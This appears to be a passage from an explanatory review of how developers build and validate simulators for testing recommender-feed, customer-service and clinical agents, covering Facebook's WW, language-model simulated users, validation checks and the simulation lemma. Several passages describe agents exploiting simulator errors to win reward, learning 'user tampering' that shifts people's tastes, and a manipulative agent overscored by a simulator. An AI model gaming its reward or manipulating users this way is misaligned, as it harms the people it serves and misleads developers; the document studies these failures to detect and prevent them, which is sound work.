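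Developers can rarely tell from logs how strongly recommendations change users' tastes. If someone watches more football in June than in May, their taste may have changed, the recommender may have shown them more football, or the World Cup may have started. Developers should therefore run the simulator with several values for the strength of this effect and report which conclusions depend on the choice. The value also determines whether an agent can learn user tampering, which means changing users' tastes to increase its own reward.

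Many simulators keep the network of who follows whom fixed, but some let it change. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) lists two, Unicoon and PolicySim, in which connections evolve alongside the recommender. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes another, GGBond, which updates friendships and trust based on shared interests and compatible personalities.

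The starting network can also affect the result. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) simulated an echo chamber on a fixed network. They found that measures of polarisation changed consistently depending on how strongly like-minded users were linked and which users had the most connections. A developer who invents the network therefore partly determines the simulation's result.

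### The reward and the agent

The reward should use only what the live platform can measure, such as clicks, saves or return visits. A simulator also contains variables the platform can't observe, such as a user's true interests. The agent shouldn't receive these, but developers should record them so they can detect when the agent is raising clicks at the user's expense.

It makes sense to run the old recommender in the simulator before adding a new agent. If the simulated users don't respond to it roughly as the real ones did, testing anything else there is of little use. The new agent should then work under the live app's limits, including its catalogue and feedback delays.

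Most platforms also retrain their recommenders on new clicks, and the simulator has to copy this loop. Suppose two videos are equally good, but one gets a few more clicks on the first day by luck. The retrained recommender shows that video more often, so it gets even more clicks. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) cites an open-source simulation in which repeated retraining amplified this kind of popularity bias. A test that trains the recommender only once would miss this effect.

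### Facebook's WW

The first Oralytics simulator modelled people's brushing but not the servers. By contrast, *WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes WW, a Facebook system in which simulated users act on the real platform code. A friend request from one of these bots to another goes through the same back-end software as a real one, part of an infrastructure of hundreds of millions of lines of code. The bots call Facebook's internal software directly instead of using the app's screens.

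Running bots on the real platform is safe only if they can't reach real people. WW isolates them with the platform's own privacy controls and a software layer, called the mechanism, that determines what each bot can see and do. Bots that only read could in principle look at real data, because they can't change anything. For bots that post or send messages, Facebook generates large artificial social networks. Engineers also have to keep the bots out of the company's usage statistics and stop them from using so much computing power that the platform crashes.

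Engineers can also use this layer to test a new privacy restriction on the bots without changing the platform's code. They can then compare the behavior of a group of bots under the restriction with that of a group without it.

Facebook uses reinforcement learning in WW to train the simulated users, whereas the other simulators described here train or test the program that serves users. In one example, a bot playing a scammer gets a reward for finding suitable targets, which are bots that follow fixed rules. Facebook then searches for changes to the platform that make the scammer fail but hardly affect ordinary users.

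Ahlgren and colleagues distinguish two kinds of realism. Platform realism is the degree to which a simulation uses the real platform, and end-user realism is how closely the simulated users behave like real ones. WW is always meant to have platform realism, but only some tests need end-user realism. For Facebook Messenger, bots that simply kept messaging one another were enough to expose some faults, because those faults reduced the number of messages. The scam test needs more realistic bots, both as scammers and as targets.

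Realistic simulated users matter most when testing a feed agent. A perfect copy of Facebook's code can't predict whether a teenager will enjoy a video. Using the real code also limits speed, because the simulation can't run faster than the platform, and speeding up the bots can cause errors that would never occur at normal speed.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since published more about WW. *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (Tuli, Bojarczuk and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that turns records of user reports into tests of the moderation system. One bot posts something, a second reports it, and a third plays the human moderator. The test passes if the platform takes the same action as in the real case. From 3 million records, the tool produced 2,464 candidate tests and kept the 39 most reliable. The candidates covered 24.1% of violation types on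 average, compared with 3.5% for tests written by hand. But each test uses the original moderators' decision as the correct answer, so if they were wrong, the test passes only when the platform repeats their mistake.

*Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations* (Alshahwan, Blasi and colleagues, 2024) describes the other advance, which was to let bots build up friends, posts and messages before testing began. Across five apps, automated tests with these bots found on average 115% more faults than tests with new accounts. Meta also runs a "Test Universe" of about 82,000 simulated users, where employees can take over an account to try features. More than 21,000 had done so by August 2023.

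In the Test Universe, each bot has a setting for how often it posts, replies or sells things. These settings are enough to test whether a button works, but they don't describe how a person's interests respond to a feed.

### Simulators for recommender research

Simulators built for recommender research model the users in more detail and reduce the platform to a few lines of code. An early and influential one is RecSim, a toolkit Google released in 2019, in which the developer specifies what users and items are like and how users choose between items. In one of its example worlds, the items range from "chocolate", which is tempting now but lowers the user's long-term satisfaction, to "kale", which does the reverse, so an agent has to learn not to recommend only chocolate.

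RecSim doesn't need any real data, because the developer specifies how its simulated users behave. This makes it useful for testing whether a learning method can plan ahead at all, but it provides no evidence about how much clickbait real users will tolerate.

KuaiSim, released in 2023, is closer to a real platform. Its developers fitted it to KuaiRand, a public dataset of logs from the video app Kuaishou. It has separate models for how users react to a list of videos, when they leave and how soon they come back. KuaiRand includes videos that the app inserted into people's feeds at random, which can reduce exposure bias. KuaiSim still represents users as lists of features and past views. It doesn't model friendships between users or how they read captions.

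Sim2Rec, also from 2023, assumes that any fitted simulator will be wrong. Its developers build a set of simulators with different patterns of user behaviour and train one policy across all of them. The policy learns to infer which pattern fits a user from their recent behaviour, and to act accordingly. The developers tested it on the ride-hailing platform DiDi, so the results are evidence about drivers rather than social media users. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, describe a related method from robotics, which varies properties such as weight and friction during training. Both methods need the variations to include something close to reality.

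Wei and colleagues criticise older simulators for modelling only the preferences that appear inside the system and ignoring outside knowledge and the reasoning behind a choice. For example, a model fitted to viewing records alone can't predict that interest in a football team will collapse the day after the team is knocked out of a tournament. Many researchers now hope that language models can supply the missing knowledge and reasoning.

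### Language models as users

RecAgent, in 2023, was the first framework to use language models as simulated users of a recommender, according to *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025). In *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues surveyed papers on recommenders that involve language-model agents and found that the share using these agents to simulate users rose from 13.3% in 2024 to 24.7% in 2025.

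The simplest way to simulate a user is to have a language model play one based on a profile. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, created 15,000 users for a simulated version of Twitter. They drew each user's age, gender and education from real population statistics, and GPT-4o-mini played all of them. In each of 20 rounds, a user received a feed of 40 real tweets and decided which to like, comment on or repost, and whom to follow. Users could remember the last five rounds.

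A second way is to build each simulated user from a real person's logs. Wei and colleagues turn a person's records into a short text listing, for example, their age group, their job and the films they have rated. A language model then picks one item from a lettered list. Larger models predicted people's real choices better than smaller ones, and training a small model on real choices made it considerably more accurate. On news articles, though, two much larger models without this training still did better than the small trained one.

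Logs record what people chose but not why, so Wei and colleagues have language models write the reasons. For each choice, a model describes what prompted the person, which features of the items mattered and how the person weighed them. The researchers keep only the examples in which the reasoning leads to the choice the person made. This makes the training data cleaner, but the reasons may still be false, because a model can write a convincing explanation for an accidental click.

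The clearest gain from language models is that simulated users can react to wording. When Li and colleagues showed some users news posts under the names of celebrities instead of news organisations, the users interacted with them about 50% more often. A model that represents posts only by their click history couldn't have predicted this change, because no such posts had existed before. Users simulated by language models can also talk to one another, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that they can take the whole of a long thread into account.

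The same experiment also showed weaknesses in the simulated users. Moving two news posts to the top of the feed made them interact with news more than four times as often as adding four news posts at random positions. But without any intervention, 70% of all interactions were with the first three posts, and the top post got the same response whether or not it was news. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll, whereas the model reads all 40 posts as one long text. Language models are known to treat the beginning of a long text differently, so Li and colleagues advise caution about the size of the effect of moving news to the top. Their result for adding news pointed in the same direction as a field experiment on YouTube, but they know of no comparable human study of moving it to the top.

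The simulated users were also suspiciously alike. Those with doctorates interacted with news only about 20% more than those who had not finished high school, and the interventions worked about equally well for every age, gender and level of education. Li and colleagues present this as a sign that the effects are robust, but it could equally mean that one model was simulating every user in much the same way. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) lists lack of variety and social biases from the training data as known faults of such simulations, and a later conference version says models act like an "average persona". Lack of variety matters for safety testing because the people a feed harms are often unusual.

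The researchers also removed the 1,165 users who never interacted with anything. Real platforms have many people who only read, and a feed can affect them too.

The feeds in this experiment were random, so no agent was learning from the users' reactions. Training one would require simulating reactions to far more than the 300,000 feeds that these users read, which is why Wei and colleagues put so much effort into making small models good enough.

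### The dispute over language-model users

The most thorough critique is Larooij and Törnberg's *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), a review of 35 studies in which language models played interacting people. In 15 of them, the only evidence that the simulation was realistic was a judgement that it looked realistic, sometimes made by another language model.

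Their main objection is that researchers often don't check the behaviours that matter to their question. For example, a study of how a feed algorithm affects people may show that its simulated posts read like real ones, but the algorithm's effect depends on what users share, how they respond to what they see and whom they follow. In close comparisons, simulated text tends to be longer, more polite and more articulate than real text. In the reviewed study that introduced OASIS, the software Li and colleagues later used, simulated users also followed the crowd more than people do.

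Larooij and Törnberg also warn about leakage. Language models are trained on research about echo chambers, so a simulation that produces an echo chamber may only be reproducing that research. This is a serious problem when testing a feed, because the best-known harms are the ones that appear most in the training data.

Most of the studies ran their simulation only once, partly because of the cost. Larooij and Törnberg give an example with 100 users, 10 interactions per step and 100 steps, which takes 100,000 calls to a model. At June 2025 prices, one run cost $5 with the cheapest OpenAI model and $100 with a better one. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, with ten repeats, takes 1,000 runs and would cost $5,000 or $100,000. (The paper gives the second figure as $500,000, which doesn't match its own prices.) The example also allows only 100 tokens, or about 75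 words, of input per call, far less than a feed of 40 posts would need.

*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, an April 2025 preprint, asked whether language models add anything to social simulation beyond novelty. The version published that November takes a somewhat softer position. It still doubts that these simulations can produce reliable findings, but suggests that they could be useful for exploring ideas early on.

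*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) makes the optimistic case, aiming for simulations accurate enough that researchers can use the output as if it came from human subjects. This has some support in simple settings. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) concludes from earlier research that language models reproduce many human behaviours when the decision is clearly specified, but that it is unclear how well they do when it isn't. Deciding whether to keep scrolling at one in the morning is not clearly specified in the way that choosing one film from a list of five is.

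Later work mostly accepts the criticism and tries to address it. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) cites Larooij and Törnberg and replaces judgements of plausibility with a harder test, in which the model must predict how a specific real person responded to a specific post. This test is clearly better, although a model that predicts people's comments well could still be wrong about what they scroll past. *Position: Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* calls for shared benchmarks and open data before anyone uses these simulations for high-stakes decisions.

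Ye and colleagues argue that even a realistic simulation isn't enough if its results depend on trivial choices. They had language models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The researchers wrote the same instructions as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. The format alone changed GPT-5.2's rate of cooperation by up to 76 percentage points. The same change in format changed another model's rate by only 1 point, so developers can't assume that a check on one model holds for another.

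A two-player game is very different from a social media feed, but a simulated user's profile is this kind of instruction. Ye and colleagues propose that the amount of checking should rise with the strength of the claim, from generating ideas, to explaining why something happens, to recommending a policy. Approving an agent for live use should require checks as strict as those for recommending a policy. At a minimum, developers should rewrite the profiles, shuffle the feeds, switch to a second model and repeat each run, and discard any result that doesn't hold up across these tests.

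For most feed agents, a sensible compromise is to predict whether users click or leave with a model fitted to logs, and to use language models only where the wording of posts matters. This costs less to run and limits how much the language model's quirks distort the simulation.

### Matching the design to the question

No single design suits every test, and extra detail in the wrong place only adds cost and new sources of error.

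| Question | Data needed | Detail required | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a software change break posting, messaging or reporting? | Typical patterns of activity | Real platform code with rough users | Misses harms that depend on how people react to content |
| Which learning method gets more clicks in a session? | Logs of everything shown, its position and the response, with some posts shown at random | A model of choosing, ignoring and leaving | Overrates posts that the old system showed only to fans |
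| Will people still use the app next month? | Months of logs for each person, including those who left | Changing tastes and a model of when people return | Mistakes outside events for effects of the feed |
| Could the feed polarise its users? | Repeated opinion surveys and records of who follows whom | Changing opinions and a changing network | Returns the effect that the designers built in |
| How might people react to a new label or a new kind of post? | Real posts, varied profiles and real people's responses | Users that can read, usually language models | Users too alike, and results that depend on wording or position |

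## Checking whether a simulator predicts reality

Developers have to check whether a simulator's people respond as real ones would. Papers use "validation" both for matching last year's average click rate and for forecasting the results of next month's trial, but only the forecast is good evidence about a new policy.

### Five checks

From weakest to strongest, developers can check whether a simulator:

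1. **Matches averages and spread.** Simulated people click, brush or walk about as often as real ones, and differ from one another about as much.
2. **Predicts held-out behaviour.** It predicts what people did in records that the developers left out when fitting it.
3. **Predicts the effect of an action.** It predicts how much behaviour changes when someone gets a reminder instead of silence.
4. **Ranks policies correctly.** Given several policies with known real results, it puts them in the right order.
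5. **Predicts a live result fixed in advance.** The developers write down a prediction before a live test starts and compare it with the outcome.

A simulator can match the average click rate in real data and still miss how the rate changes over the day. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with a film-rating dataset in which the click rate was 11% in the morning, 21% in the afternoon, 35% in the evening and 28% at night. Two older simulators gave 25% in all four periods. Their average for the whole day was only about a point off, but they could not help a developer find out whether a feed keeps people up at night. The paper's own simulator, ContextSim, gives each simulated user a daily schedule and came closer, with 16%, 24%, 37% and 23%.

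ADAPT also used the first check and found that about 90% to 98% of real measurements fell inside the simulated range. The second check would have required leaving some data out of the fitting. Leaving out random days makes the test too easy, because the simulator can do well by reproducing each person's habits from the remaining days. Leaving out all the data from some people, or the last few weeks of the study, is closer to how developers will use the simulator.

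The biggest gap is between predicting behaviour and predicting the effect of an action. Suppose people go for a walk on 45% of days with a reminder and 35% of days without one, and the old policy sent reminders on a random half of days. A simulator that ignores reminders and has everyone walk on 40% of days matches the average exactly. If developers use it to guess what happened on each held-out day, its best guess is always "no walk", which is right 60% of the time. A simulator with the correct rates for both kinds of day would score the same 60%, because a walk is less likely than not even with a reminder, so it would also guess "no walk" every day.

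Scoring the predicted probabilities instead of the guesses barely helps distinguish the two simulators. The mean squared error is 0.2400 for the simulator that ignores reminders and 0.2375 for the perfect one. Most of what people do depends little on the agent's actions, so a simulator can predict behaviour well and still be useless for choosing between actions.

A simulator can also predict the effect of a single reminder correctly but misjudge a policy for sending many. Suppose it correctly adds ten percentage points for each reminder but doesn't model how people start ignoring daily reminders. It will rank daily reminders above reminders every other day, even though reminders every other day may work better for real users.

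In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) explain that a simulator that statistically matched whole sequences of real events under every policy would also give every policy its correct value. But developers have records from only one or two policies, and a new agent may spend most of its time in situations that those policies rarely reached.

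A simulator also doesn't have to reproduce everything. In an example from Dann and colleagues, a simulator that leaves out the static on a background television copies the scene poorly but can still estimate every policy's value perfectly. The preference simulator that Carroll and colleagues trained gave a manipulative agent about twice its true score, but still correctly ranked it below the safer agent. Failing an early check is therefore a reason to investigate a simulator, but doesn't always disqualify it.

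The fourth check is stronger evidence when it compares more policies. Random guessing would put one pair in the right order half the time, but would get five separate pairs all right only about 3% of the time.

The fifth check guards against choosing the simulator after seeing the trial's result. Suppose a worthless simulator has a 15% chance of predicting an effect within 30% of the real one. If a team tries eight such simulators on a finished trial, there is a 73% chance that at least one looks accurate. Before the trial, the team should therefore name one simulator, one outcome and a predicted range, and state what result would count as a failure. The prediction should cover possible harms as well as the reward.

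### How small errors accumulate

An agent that plans ahead depends on a long chain of simulated steps, so small errors in each step can build up. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement-learning theory, bounds how large the resulting error can get.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator reproduces them exactly. Let *e* be the simulator's largest error in predicting what happens next. This error is measured as total variation, the largest difference between the real and simulated probabilities of any event at the next step. If 40% of people in some state would open the app tomorrow and the simulator predicts 41%, the error is at least 0.01. For the bound to hold, *e* must cover every state and action, including rare ones.

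With discount factor γ, the highest total value a policy can have is 1/(1 − γ). Let *D* be the largest gap, over all starting states, between a policy's real value and its simulated value. Following the policy for one step adds to this gap in two ways:

- With probability at most *e*, the simulated person ends up in a different state from the real one. The most this can cost is the whole future, so it contributes at most γ*e*/(1 − γ).
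- If both end up in the same state, the simulator can still be wrong about everything after that, by at most *D*. Discounted by one step, this contributes at most γ*D*.

Together these give

*D* ≤ γ*e*/(1 − γ) + γ*D*

and moving γ*D* to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives

*D* ≤ γ*e*/(1 − γ)²

The square in the denominator is why a long horizon does so much damage. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that this standard bound is too pessimistic, because it keeps adding new errors even after the simulated person has gone completely astray. They replaced it with

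*D* ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − *e*))

For *e* = 0.01, the two bounds are:

| γ | Highest possible value | Standard bound on the error | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the standard bound is almost useless. If a policy scores 60 out of 100 in the simulator, its real value could be anywhere from 0 to 100. At γ = 0.75, which Pinterest's feed agent uses, the same one-step error in the simulator can shift the result by at most 3% of the maximum.

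These are worst cases, and most errors partly cancel out. But Lobel and Parr show that their bound is exact by building a case that reaches it. In an app, this case would be a real user who stays forever and earns a reward of 1 at every step, and a simulated user who has a 1% chance of leaving for good at each step. After 100 steps, only 37% of simulated users remain. At γ = 0.99, the policy's value is about 50 in the simulator but 100 in reality. So a simulator that will run for many steps needs a separate check on how many people leave, even if it predicts their clicks well.

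If developers train a policy in the simulator and then use it live, the possible loss doubles, because the simulator may underestimate the best policy and also overestimate the one that scores highest in simulation. At γ = 0.95, the chosen policy could fall short of the best one by as much as 6.4 out of 20.

Developers also rarely know *e*. Estimating a probability near 40% to within one percentage point takes about 9,200 observations of the same action in the same state, while the first Oralytics simulator was based on 1,792 brushing sessions in total. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma, with one term for the simulator's error and another for how far the new policy departs from the one that produced the data. A simulator can therefore be reliable for small changes to an existing reminder schedule but unreliable for a completely new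 one.

### How agents exploit a simulator's errors

The bound covers any policy, including one chosen without regard to the simulator's mistakes. A trained agent is a harder test of the simulator because it searches for whatever earns a high simulated reward, and some of the highest rewards may result from simulator errors. Dann and colleagues call this "simulator exploitation". They point out that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one transition that an agent learns to reach repeatedly.

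Rare events make such errors almost inevitable. Suppose a feed's logs contain 10,000 unusual sequences of videos, each seen by only two users, and the true chance of a user saving the last video is 5% for each sequence. By luck alone, both users will have saved the last video in about 25 of the sequences. A simulator that fits the logs too closely will predict a 100% save rate for those 25 sequences. This hardly affects its average accuracy, because almost nobody sees them, but an agent trained in the simulator will try to show one of them to everybody.

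An agent can benefit from a simulator's mistakes without intending to cheat. The same thing happens when developers compare many finished policies and keep the one with the highest simulated score. That policy is usually fairly good, but it also benefits from the simulator's mistakes, so its score tends to be too high.

One remedy is to use several simulators and give the agent the average or the lowest of their predictions. In the feed example, a second simulator that groups similar videos might predict a save rate of 6%, and the false 100% would no longer attract the agent. Disagreement between simulators is also a useful warning. But the simulators have to differ in more than their random starting values. If they were all trained on the same confounded hospital records, they may all make the same wrong prediction.

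Developers can also penalise the agent for entering unfamiliar states, for example by subtracting twice the simulator's uncertainty from each reward. A rare sequence with a predicted reward of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.6 then scores −0.2, while a familiar video with a reward of 0.08 and an uncertainty of 0.01 scores 0.06, so the agent chooses the familiar video. The penalty keeps the agent close to the old policy, so the agent may miss real improvements. The penalty also works only if the simulator's uncertainty is high where its errors are large.

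The most direct remedy is to train the agent, collect new real responses in the situations it tries to reach, refit the simulator and repeat. Dann and colleagues make this search systematic by treating it as a game. One player adjusts the simulator to reduce its errors, while an opponent looks for the policy whose simulated value is furthest from its real value. The researchers prove that the opponent's task is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, in which the reward at each step is an estimate of the simulator's error.

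In their experiments on continuous-control tasks, this reduced prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. It would be harder to justify with people, because the opponent steers towards the situations developers understand least. A social media app could show a few volunteers the suspicious sequences, using videos from a screened pool. For a drug, the sensible response to a suspicious region is usually to keep the agent out of it.

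An easier way to test whether an agent exploits flaws in its simulator is to run it in a second simulator that it never trained in. If its score drops sharply, it probably learned the first simulator's quirks, but a stable score doesn't rule out an error that both simulators share.

### Swapping the simulated user

*SimRec* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of simulated user matters. The agent is a small language model that searches a shop's catalogue, inspects products, asks the customer questions and recommends an item. A larger language model plays the customer and explains what is wrong with each rejected product. One measure was how often the agent's final recommendation was a correct item across 901 shopping requests.

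| Model playing the customer | Final recommendation correct |
|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 22.42% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus (default) | 24.08% |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.42% |

The highest and lowest results differ by 4 percentage points, or 36 requests. Training improved the agent by 2.88 points. By this measure, the choice of simulated customer mattered more than training, although with 901 requests, part of either difference could be chance. On the paper's main measure, which scores how high the correct items rank in the agent's searches, training mattered slightly more. It added 3.19 points, while the results with the three simulated customers differed by up to 2.52.

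The experiment used no real customers, so it can't establish which simulated customer is the most realistic. GLM-5.1 may give more useful feedback than a person would, though Zhang and colleagues accept that their results don't establish a difference in feedback quality. Still, a developer who reports one success rate from one simulated user leaves out a large source of uncertainty.

### Simulated and human customers

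*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests how realistic such customers are by comparing them with people. It uses 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop. In the study, 451 people played the customers, and 31 language models played the same roles. The agent and the tasks stayed the same, so any difference came from the customers.

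The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers. It did better with most general-purpose models as customers, and reached 77.8% with the most favourable ones. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". The simulated customers gave all their details at the start, stayed polite and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. For example, 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of the human messages.

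The researchers combined six measures of similarity into an index from 0 to 100. The measures covered how customers wrote, shared information, asked for clarification and reacted to errors, how often the agent succeeded with them, and how they rated it. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator scored 76.0, and four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people scored lower.

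Telling a model to behave more like a person didn't fix the problem either. In a small trial on 50 tasks, the researchers wrote instructions for GPT-5-mini based on the differences they had found. Some of the model's habits moved closer to human ones, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Simulated customers were also poor judges. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by 55% of the scale's length. The test's automatic score differed from people's judgments too. People considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations scored as failures. An agent trained on that score would often get no reward for conversations that had satisfied the customer.

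The human customers were paid participants playing a role. Someone whose own flight has just been cancelled may be less patient still, so the agent might score even lower with real customers. Zhou and colleagues still suggest using simulated users to compare many agents, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents' ranking holds.

### Comparisons with live A/B tests

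Rerunning past A/B tests in a simulator is a closer test of the fourth check. Bougie and colleagues did this with 55 experiments from a large food-recommendation platform, each comparing several recommendation strategies over thousands of user sessions. For each experiment, they created one simulated user per real participant, using only information from before the test. They then compared how many pages the simulated users and the real participants visited.

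The study used Spearman correlation, which ranges from −1 for two rankings in opposite order to 1 for identical rankings. ContextSim had a higher correlation with the real results than the other simulators tested. This comparison is better evidence than a match with past ratings because it covers many changes to a working recommender.

A high correlation can mislead, however, if the calculation pools strategies from different experiments. Suppose keen users visited 10 pages with strategy A and 11 with strategy B, and casual users in another experiment visited 3 and 4. If a simulator predicts 11 and 10 for the keen users and 4 and 3 for the casual ones, it ranks the strategies in the wrong order both times, yet the Spearman correlation is 0.6. With the same error in each of 55 experiments as clearly separated as these, the correlation would exceed 0.99. Developers should therefore also report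 how often the simulator's predictions identified the better strategy within each experiment. Spearman correlation also ignores the size of effects, so a simulator that predicted every difference at a tenth of its true size could still score 1.

Bougie and colleagues used ContextSim to choose settings for a live recommender. People then viewed 58.9% of recommended items, compared with 52.1% under the original settings and 53.5% under settings chosen with a standard offline accuracy measure. This comes close to the fifth check, since they used the simulator to choose the settings before the real results existed. But the deployment tested whether those settings did well, not whether a predicted number was accurate. The description of the deployment also doesn't mention assigning users at random, so something other than the settings may have contributed to the increase.

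*USERARENA* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) provides the most informative comparison because it measures the size of an effect. The researchers rebuilt the feed and product pages of one of Asia's largest shopping platforms and collected 64,729 real sessions from 11,010 of its users. They first tested whether simulated shoppers attempted valid actions, chose the same next action as the real person, and produced similar sessions, group differences and final outcomes. These tests all compare simulated shoppers with people's recorded behaviour, so they belong to the first two checks.

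The platform had also run an A/B test of two ranking policies. Zhao and colleagues gave each policy 5,000 simulated shoppers, calculated the difference in click rate and divided it by the difference among real users. A ratio of 1 would mean the simulator had predicted the real difference exactly.

| Simulated shopper | Correct next action, in single sessions | Simulated effect ÷ real effect |
|---|---|---|
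| Qwen3.5-2B, without special training | – | 0.004 |
| AlignUSER | 25% | 0.020 |
| Shop-R1 | 19% | 0.162 |
| Customer-R1 | 31% | 0.191 |
| STA | 29% | 0.297 |
| OPTD | 32% | 0.713 |
| GPT-6-Sol | – | 1.576 |
| GPT-6-Luna | – | 2.154 |

OPTD is the team's own simulator, a small language model trained with guidance from a copy that was also given a summary of what each shopper wanted. OPTD and Customer-R1 were almost equally good at predicting the next action, but OPTD reproduced 71% of the real effect and Customer-R1 only 19%. Customer-R1 is the clearest real example of a simulator that predicts held-out behaviour well but the effect of a change badly.

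Matching the overall click rate did not guarantee that a simulator would reproduce the A/B test result either. When the researchers simulated several visits by the same shopper, STA had the smallest error in click rate, about a quarter of OPTD's, but it reproduced less than a third of the effect in the A/B test.

Simulators that looked realistic weren't always accurate. Three annotators compared pairs of real and simulated sessions and tried to spot the simulated one. They were unsure about Customer-R1 in 47% of cases, more often than about any other simulator they judged. The large general-purpose models roughly doubled the effect, while most of the specialised ones understated it. A developer using GPT-6-Luna would have expected more than twice the real gain, while one using AlignUSER would have concluded that the two policies were practically the same.

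The result covers only shopping and a single pair of policies, so it doesn't show whether OPTD would reach 0.7 on another pair. Dividing future predictions by 0.71 to correct them would therefore be a mistake. Zhao and colleagues also report the ratios without confidence intervals, which could be wide. In an invented example with figures ordinary for a shopping site, each simulated shopper sees 50 items, the click rate is 5% and the real effect is 0.2 percentage points. Chance alone could then put OPTD's ratio anywhere between about 0.1 and 1.3.

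The team also compared its simulators with an A/B test that had already finished, so the comparison did not test a prediction made in advance. Still, few simulator papers make any such comparison, and Lin and colleagues list calibrating simulated users among the field's unresolved problems.

### From shoppers to feeds and patients

Given these results, a feed simulator whose users look realistic may still get the size of an effect wrong. The Pinterest figures suggest that such errors also occur in feeds. The simulated gain was 0.58 times the real gain for videos watched for at least ten seconds and 1.30 times the real gain for saves, so no single correction would have fixed both.

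A feed is probably harder to simulate than a shop, because a shopper usually stops after finding what they want, while a feed has no natural end and can change what people want. Bougie and colleagues warn that simulators of continuous media feeds may need to model how preferences change, especially if developers use them to train a policy that influences people over time. The live comparisons also measured engagement, such as clicks and page visits, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a simulator can predict lost sleep or polarisation.

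In healthcare, the evidence from customer service is most relevant to agents that talk with patients. Zhou and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to clinical settings, but a simulated patient that reports every symptom clearly would make a medical agent look better for the same reason. ResidencyRL tries to prevent this by having its simulated patients give short answers and withhold details. It is not yet known whether those rules make the patients realistic. Developers could test this in much the same way, by having volunteers and language models play patients from the same written cases and comparing how often the agent misses a red flag.

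The five checks also apply to a glucose simulator, but they don't carry over directly because it fails in different ways. Its equations may leave out illness, stress or a badly placed pump, whereas a language model may produce replies that are too polite. Developers need measurements from real bodies to carry out the checks.

App messages are the easiest place to run such a test in health, because researchers can randomise a harmless reminder many times for each person. They could fit a simulator to the first half of a trial, record the effect it predicts for the second half, and then compare that prediction with the real result. But most trials are too small to make this a precise test. Suppose an app decides whether to send a reminder to each of 40 people 12 times a week for 12 weeks, which makes 5,760 decisions, and that people go for a walk after 33% of the decisions to send one and 30%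 of the decisions not to. The margin of error on that 3-point effect is about 2.4 points, so a simulator that predicted an effect of either 1 point or 5 points would pass. Agreement with a small trial is therefore weak evidence for a simulator, though a large disagreement is still a good reason to reject it.

Developers can't randomise drug doses freely, even in a large trial. If clinicians consider 6 to 8 units of insulin reasonable for a meal, a trial could compare 6 with 8, but nobody could ethically give 15 to test the simulator's prediction. The simulator's predictions for such doses rest on its equations alone, so developers who have checked it only between 6 and 8 units should restrict the live agent to that range.

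## Testing on past records and in shadow mode

Developers of insulin agents have equations to test against, but many areas of medicine have nothing comparable. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) note in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* that sepsis has no high-performance simulator for exploring safety limits without putting patients at risk.

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's reaction to an infection. Before the COVID-19 pandemic it affected about 250,000 people a year in the UK and killed 48,000 of them, according to Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, a registry entry for a planned study. Doctors keep patients' blood pressure up with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that narrow blood vessels. Too little treatment leaves the organs short of blood, while too much fluid can damage them, and specialists disagree about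 the right doses.

Without a simulator, developers can still test an agent on past records and then in shadow mode, where it runs on real cases without affecting care. Researchers have tested the AI Clinician, the best-known agent for sepsis, both ways.

### The AI Clinician

A team that included researchers at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician in 2018. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. The developers divided each patient's stay in intensive care into four-hour steps. A clustering program then sorted the steps into 750 groups with similar vital signs and laboratory results, and these groups are the agent's states.

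At each step the agent chooses one of five levels of fluids and one of five levels of vasopressors, 25 combinations in all. It receives a reward only at the end, positive if the patient is alive 90 days after admission and negative if not. The developers used the records to estimate how often each treatment in each state led to every other state, then calculated which treatment gave the best chance of survival.

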